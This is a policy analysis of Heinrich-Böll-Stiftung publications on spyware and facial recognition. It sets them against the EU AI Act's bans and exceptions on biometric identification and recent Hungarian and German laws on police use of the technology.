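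The Brussels office's other analysis from that summer was Konrad Bleyer-Simon's *Pegasus in Hungary* (2021), which the Prague office had published first. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO, could break into a phone without the owner clicking on anything, read the messages and operate the camera. *Pegasus in Hungary* describes a leak of 50,000 phone numbers, 300 of them Hungarian. The leaked data pointed to ten governments, and Hungary's was the only one in the EU. Forensic evidence suggested that someone had hacked the phones of two investigative reporters, Szabolcs Panyi and András Szabó, a few days after they had sent questions to Hungarian ministries. There was no such evidence for many of the other numbers, because the owners had since changed phones.

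Bleyer-Simon argues that the harm extends well beyond the people hacked, because sources who know the government can trace them will stop talking to journalists. He also blames Hungarian law, which lets the justice minister authorise secret surveillance without a judge and gives journalists no special protection. The European Court of Human Rights had already found a violation of Article 8 in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), partly because the measures could cover virtually anyone and the executive alone ordered them.

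Hungary's data protection commissioner, Attila Péterfalvi, later looked into a hundred cases and found all of them legal, according to XpatLoop's *Hungarian Pegasus Spyware Report Everything was Legal* (2022). Part of his report will stay secret until the end of 2050. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU), which represents seven people affected by the scandal, objects in *The Hungarian government does everything to cover up the Pegasus affair* that surveillance can satisfy the letter of Hungarian law and still breach fundamental rights. The dispute in Serbia also involves this difference between legality and respect for fundamental rights.

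Unlike the Afghan case, this one has little to do with the reuse of data, because whoever hacked the reporters wanted their data from the start. Instead, a power that Hungarian law grants for national security was apparently used for another purpose. Pegasus is also used against chosen individuals, so a ban on indiscriminate surveillance would not have protected Panyi or Szabó. But the point about sources also applies to face recognition. A source who meets a reporter in a café can leave his phone at home, but face recognition on the street outside would still identify him.

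The foundation's Brussels office lists several shorter articles on privacy and data. Judging by their summaries, none is mainly about facial recognition.

| Date | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Shmyla Khan | Surveillance of women as a form of social sorting |
| July 2019 | Sabine Muscat and Zora Siebert | Data protection and security in connected cars |
| June 2020 | Frederike Kaltheuner | Failures of British technology policy in the pandemic |
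| September 2020 | Deepika Yadav | Fitness trackers for detecting Covid-19 |
| June 2022 | José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira and Thiago Guimarães Moraes | Efficiency as an argument for sharing personal data in Brazil |
| March 2023 | Alba Çela | An app that ranks supporters of Albania's Socialist Party by their activity on social media |

The Tel Aviv office published two papers on contact tracing in Israel during the pandemic and one by Rena Tangens on forty years of the German privacy movement.

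### Borders and feminist digital policy

The closest thing to a later text on face recognition is *Artificial intelligence and human rights* by Lena Rohrbach, who advises Amnesty International on digital rights. The Gunda Werner Institute, the part of the foundation that works on feminism and gender, published it in October 2024. Rohrbach argues that the AI Act protects refugees less than other people. In her view, the Act's ban on face recognition in public places has so many exceptions that it is "more akin to permission with restrictions", and it does not apply at border checkpoints, which the Act does not count as public places.

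Her best argument concerns software that supposedly reads emotions from faces. The Act bans it at work and in education because of the imbalance of power there, but lets migration authorities use it. The imbalance between an asylum seeker and a border guard is surely no smaller. She also objects, reasonably after Pegasus, that the Act exempts national security without defining it, and she names Hungary as a government that has already stretched the term.

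Rohrbach is less convincing when she links surveillance technology to deaths at borders. She cites a study that found a correlation between the locations of such technology, migrants' routes and the places where their remains were found. Authorities tend to put cameras where people cross, so the correlation alone can't show that the cameras drove anyone onto a more dangerous route.

The institute's other articles on AI cover different subjects. Gunda Werner Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* lists a 2019 piece on AI hype by Stefflbauer, who later spoke at the Greens/EFA webinar, and a 2023 piece by Katharina Klappheck on exploitation and exclusion in AI work. In March 2026 the organisers of a Berlin debate on face recognition in public places announced Klappheck and Rohrbach as speakers. The foundation was not an organiser; C/O Berlin's *When cameras recognize you* (2026) names the exhibition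 venue C/O Berlin and the city's agency for political education as the hosts. Klappheck had been the foundation's adviser on feminist digital policy but by then was working for the Left party's group in the Bundestag.

The Thessaloniki office has also covered surveillance at borders. The foundation's *Migration and Asylum* page has an undated podcast in which Petra Molnar and three other guests discuss whether drones, thermal cameras and AI contribute to human rights violations. The office scheduled a conference called *Brave Digital World. Questions about the new reality* for 13 November 2026 at the Goethe-Institut in Athens, but the public listing has no programme, so it is unclear whether face recognition was included.

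Elsewhere, very little has been found since 2023. The Berlin headquarters' English-language list, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, has just two articles, one on Canadian and European dependence on American technology and one on the misuse of non-sexual images of women and queer people in India. In July 2026, the foundation's migration portal added an essay on British officials' use of AI in deciding refugee claims. No text on police face recognition has been found from the Prague or Paris offices, though more may exist in German or in the offices' local languages.

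## How does this work relate to the campaign for a ban, and what did the AI Act prohibit?

The Belgrade study called for a ban in May 2021, a year after a European campaign began asking for one. In May 2020, EDRi published a paper urging the EU and its member states to stop biometric processing that amounts to mass surveillance in public places. That November, EDRi and its allies launched Reclaim Your Face, which EDRi coordinates.

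The campaign then started a European Citizens' Initiative, an EU procedure in which one million signatures oblige the European Commission to consider a proposal for a law, but not to put one forward. The Commission registered the initiative in January 2021, and it had tens of thousands of signatures when it closed in 2022. Signatories have to give official personal details, so an initiative is harder to sign than an ordinary petition.

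AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance* presents an open letter that 53 organisations sent to legislators while the Parliament was working on the AI Act. They wanted the Act's ban to cover companies as well as public bodies, and recorded images as well as live video, and they wanted every exception deleted. The letter lists Serbia among the places where protesters or political opponents had suffered from biometric surveillance or, "in some cases, even just the fear" of it, though only the fear is documented for Serbia.

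The foundation's known links to the campaign are through other people and organisations. Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* lists 22 organisations as leading the campaign, including the SHARE Foundation. The partners and supporters include AlgorithmWatch, the youth wing of Germany's Social Democrats, two Pirate parties and Patrick Breyer, who was due to close the Greens/EFA webinar. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung is not on any of these lists. The campaign accepted support from party organisations, so a rule against them can't explain the foundation's absence. The foundation publicised the campaign's central demand by publishing SHARE's study during the signature drive, but no public record shows that it joined the campaign or helped write its demands.

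### How the ban changed in the negotiations

Reclaim Your Face takes the partial ban in the Commission's April 2021 draft as a sign that lawmakers were listening to the campaign. They may have been, but the timing is weak evidence, since data protection authorities and many members of parliament had the same concern.

In December 2022 the national governments, meeting in the Council, agreed on a position that loosened the ban. The Commission's draft let police use live identification against a threat to life only if the threat was imminent. The Council dropped that condition and added threats to critical infrastructure. In June 2023 the Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for a stricter text, which banned live identification in public places for everyone, without exception, and allowed searches of recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's permission. The compromise that negotiators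 reached that December was much closer to the Commission's draft than to the Parliament's text.

| Text | Live identification by police | Live identification by others | Recorded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, April 2021 | Banned, with three exceptions | Not banned | Allowed, as high-risk |
| Belgrade study, May 2021 | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Council, December 2022 | Banned, with wider exceptions | Not banned | Allowed, as high-risk |
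| Parliament, June 2023 | Banned | Banned | Banned, except for serious crimes with a judge's permission |
| Final Act, 2024 | Banned, with three exceptions | Not banned by the Act | Allowed, as high-risk, with some extra limits |

The Parliament's text came close to what the Belgrade study had recommended. The final Act did not.

### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the prohibited practices. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

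1. searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
3. locating or identifying a person suspected of one of the crimes listed in an annex, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

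The annex includes terrorism, murder, rape and kidnapping, but also drug trafficking, sabotage and environmental crime. EDRi's guide for activists, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), describes the threshold as a minimum sentence of four years. That makes the exception look narrower than it is, because a crime qualifies if a court can impose four years or more, even if most offenders get far less. A Left party motion in the Bundestag, *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), makes the exception look broader than it is. It objects that police may look for anyone merely suspected of a crime, and omits the list and the threshold.

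Police also need permission for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. They must normally assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system beforehand. No decision that harms a person may rest on the software's output alone.

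The most important condition is that the exceptions apply only where a member state has passed a law permitting live identification. Without such a law, the ban is complete. The national law can be stricter than the Act but not looser. EDRi therefore advised campaigners to oppose these laws in each country and, where they could not stop them, to press for shorter lists of crimes or a higher sentence threshold.

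EDRi also cites Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law. The Act lets police use the system only to "confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual", which Korff takes to mean that they must already know whom they are looking for. That would rule out scanning a crowd to see who is in it, but it would hardly rule out using a watchlist, since the police already know who is on it.

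Rohrbach criticises the live ban's gaps for borders and national security, but the ban also does not cover shops, stadiums or public bodies with no police role. The summary of EDRi's guide says the Act already prohibits such use, but a later section correctly says it does not. Data protection law restricts these operators and in most cases probably forbids what they would want to do, but it too has exceptions.

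The AI Act separately prohibits selling or using AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or camera footage. The best-known target is Clearview AI, an American company that collected photographs from the web on a huge scale. The ban applies to companies as well as police and has no list of permitted purposes. Unlike a ban limited to streets and squares, it also protects people whose pictures were never taken in a public place.

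### Looser rules for recorded images

The Act treats retrospective identification as high-risk, so it is lawful if the supplier and the user meet certain duties. The supplier must have an outside body check the system. Police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person need permission from a court or an administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours after they start. They need no permission to identify a suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts linked to the offence. This exemption removes much of the protection, because police usually run such searches to put a name to an unknown face.

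The Act does forbid police from searching recordings in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a criminal case, a foreseeable threat of a crime or a missing person. But it is hard to tell what counts as recorded. The Act's definition of real-time use includes "limited short delays", so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it doesn't specify how long those delays can be. Vogtschmidt and colleagues fairly object that nobody knows when footage stops counting as real-time.

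These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July, postponed them to December 2027 along with the other duties for high-risk systems of this kind, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The bans on live recognition and scraping stayed in force. The Left's motion had asked the German government to use the Omnibus negotiations to seek a moratorium on biometric recognition in public places.

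The practical effect of the delay depends on how the Act is read, which is disputed. The more natural reading is that police can continue retrospective identification under existing national and data protection law, without the Act's extra limits, for sixteen months longer than planned. The Act requires an authorising law only for live use, and the German police have run retrospective searches for years. EDRi argued in 2024 that member states could use retrospective identification only after adapting their laws to the Act, which made it "de-facto banned" until then. If EDRi were right, the postponement would have prolonged a ban.

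The Act therefore falls short of the Belgrade study's ban on almost every point. Article 5 at least has no expiry date, but any national parliament can allow the exceptions by passing an ordinary law.

### Are narrow exceptions safe?

Governments defend the exceptions by citing cases where most people would want the police to use the technology, such as the search for an abducted child or an armed attacker on the run. The Act also requires judicial oversight, sets a time limit and imposes a duty to delete data. On this view, a total ban would sacrifice identifiable victims to prevent abuses that a court could stop.

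Campaigners answer that the police can't scan only the attacker. They need cameras, software and a watchlist ready before the emergency, and once these exist the next government can use them for something else. EDRi had warned from the start that the Act could become a "blueprint" for biometric mass surveillance. The list of crimes partly supports this concern. A sizeable city will usually have someone wanted for drug trafficking, so a police force with a cooperative court could justify running the system most of the time.

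But the Act's preamble limits each use to what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people concerned. EDRi itself suggests using this limit to challenge permanent installations, since a specific threat does not last for ever. A national law could allow only temporary cameras, installed after a judge's order and removed afterwards. The infrastructure objection would lose most of its strength, though the objection to scanning innocent people would remain. The infrastructure objection is strongest where cameras are already in place, as in Belgrade and at large German stations.

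How far governments stay within the exceptions is partly an empirical question, and there are now two early cases to go on.

### Hungary and the Pride march

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament changed the law to let the police ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Tens of thousands still marched through Budapest on 28 June, and the police later said they would not fine the participants.

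Live identification of the marchers would have broken the AI Act, because attending a banned march is a petty offence, far less serious than the crimes on the list, and does not fit the other two exceptions. If the police filmed the crowd and searched the pictures days later, Article 5 would not apply. The rule against untargeted searches might apply, but it had not yet taken effect, and the Omnibus has since delayed it further. The marchers had a better argument under the European Convention on Human Rights, since *Glukhin* also concerned a peaceful protester and a minor offence.

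This is the best evidence so far for the campaigners' fear that governments will use the technology against demonstrators. It also shows that a ban on live identification alone is not enough to protect a demonstration. The Belgrade study and the open letter rightly called for a ban to cover recorded images too.

### Germany: from opposing biometric recognition to proposing it

In 2024 EDRi thought Germany and Austria were most likely to adopt a full national ban, because they had been the most vocal critics of live identification during the negotiations. Austria had put on record that the exceptions were "too far-reaching". Germany has since moved away from a ban.

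The Greens' 2021 coalition agreement with the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP promised to rule out biometric recognition in public places through European law and to guarantee a right to anonymity in public and online. But in September 2024, after a knife attack in Solingen, the same three parties proposed the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024), a counter-terrorism bill that would have let the BKA match biometric data against publicly accessible internet data.

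The two positions are formally compatible, since searching the web is different from scanning a station, but they conflict in substance. Anyone photographed at a demonstration may appear in a picture online, where the agreement had also promised anonymity. The bill passed the Bundestag in October 2024 but failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, where conservative-led states thought the package too weak. Its failure was therefore not a victory for the campaign, and the bill should not be taken as the foundation's view.

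The present coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats has gone further. Its reform of the Federal Police law allows live face recognition at stations and other places under the force's control in special situations of danger, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). After the failed vote in July, the Bundestag voted again on 25 September without a debate. This time the law got the absolute majority it needed, n-tv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026) reported. The Bundesrat also approved it, according to *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*. This is the kind of national law that Article 5 requires. The state of Hesse had already begun live recognition around Frankfurt's main station in summer 2025, which Vogtschmidt and colleagues call the breaking of a dam.

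The government has also revived the plan to search the internet. Three bills would give new powers to the BKA, the Federal Police and criminal investigators, and a further proposal would let the migration office identify asylum seekers by their faces. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026) justifies the new powers by citing terrorism, above all by the Islamic State and its regional branches, and the effect of conflicts in the Middle East. But the power would reach beyond terrorism, because the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* would add the same kind of matching to the general code of criminal procedure.

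The scraping ban is an obstacle to the bills, because comparing one face with the whole internet requires someone to first collect the pictures, turn them into templates and index them. An expert opinion for AlgorithmWatch concluded in September 2025 that no practical search could avoid such a database. The parliament's research services then asked three more experts, who agreed. The Bundestag's *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026) examines the alternatives. Software could download pictures only when the police ask, compare them and delete them, but a single large platform holds billions of images. At an optimistic 1,000 pictures a second, ten billion would take almost four months, and many of them would have changed by then. Searching only a few websites would miss most of what the police want to find. Ordinary image search engines don't help, because they look for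 similar words and similar-looking pictures, not for the same person.

That leaves companies that already have a database. Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, told a parliamentary hearing on 21 September 2026 that using an outside provider such as the face search engine PimEyes would spare the authorities from collecting images themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, objects that such providers break the Act too. The Act's wording may support Link, since looking up a face in a finished database does not create one. But a service like PimEyes keeps adding pictures, and Article 5 bans using a system that expands a database in this way. It would at least be odd for the police to depend on a business that the same law prohibits.

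Vogtschmidt and colleagues concede that the researchers found other ways around the ban, because it covers only faces, only AI systems and only untargeted collection. A police force that collected pictures for a single investigation might comply with the ban, but its search would be slow and incomplete.

Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP defended the bills at the hearing. He argued that they separate public data from protected private communication, and let officers search only for a specific reason and under set conditions. That answers the charge that police would search at random, but not the objection from Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch that everyone would have to assume their face was in the database, whether or not the police ever looked for them. She called the bills the technical precondition for tracking everyone in public places. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at the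 federal university for public administration, thought the safeguards insufficient and rejected the government's reliance on court rulings about video cameras and number plates. Apart from the police representatives, nearly all of the eight experts wanted changes, and some wanted the powers dropped.

Outside parliament, opponents had handed over more than 167,000 signatures by the first reading in July (Baack, 2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*). AlgorithmWatch asked the government to withdraw the drafts and instead ban biometric mass recognition by public and private bodies (Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit*). It is unclear whether the Bundestag has voted on the three bills since the hearing. At least one of them, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines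 Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren*, also needs the consent of the Bundesrat, where the 2024 attempt failed.
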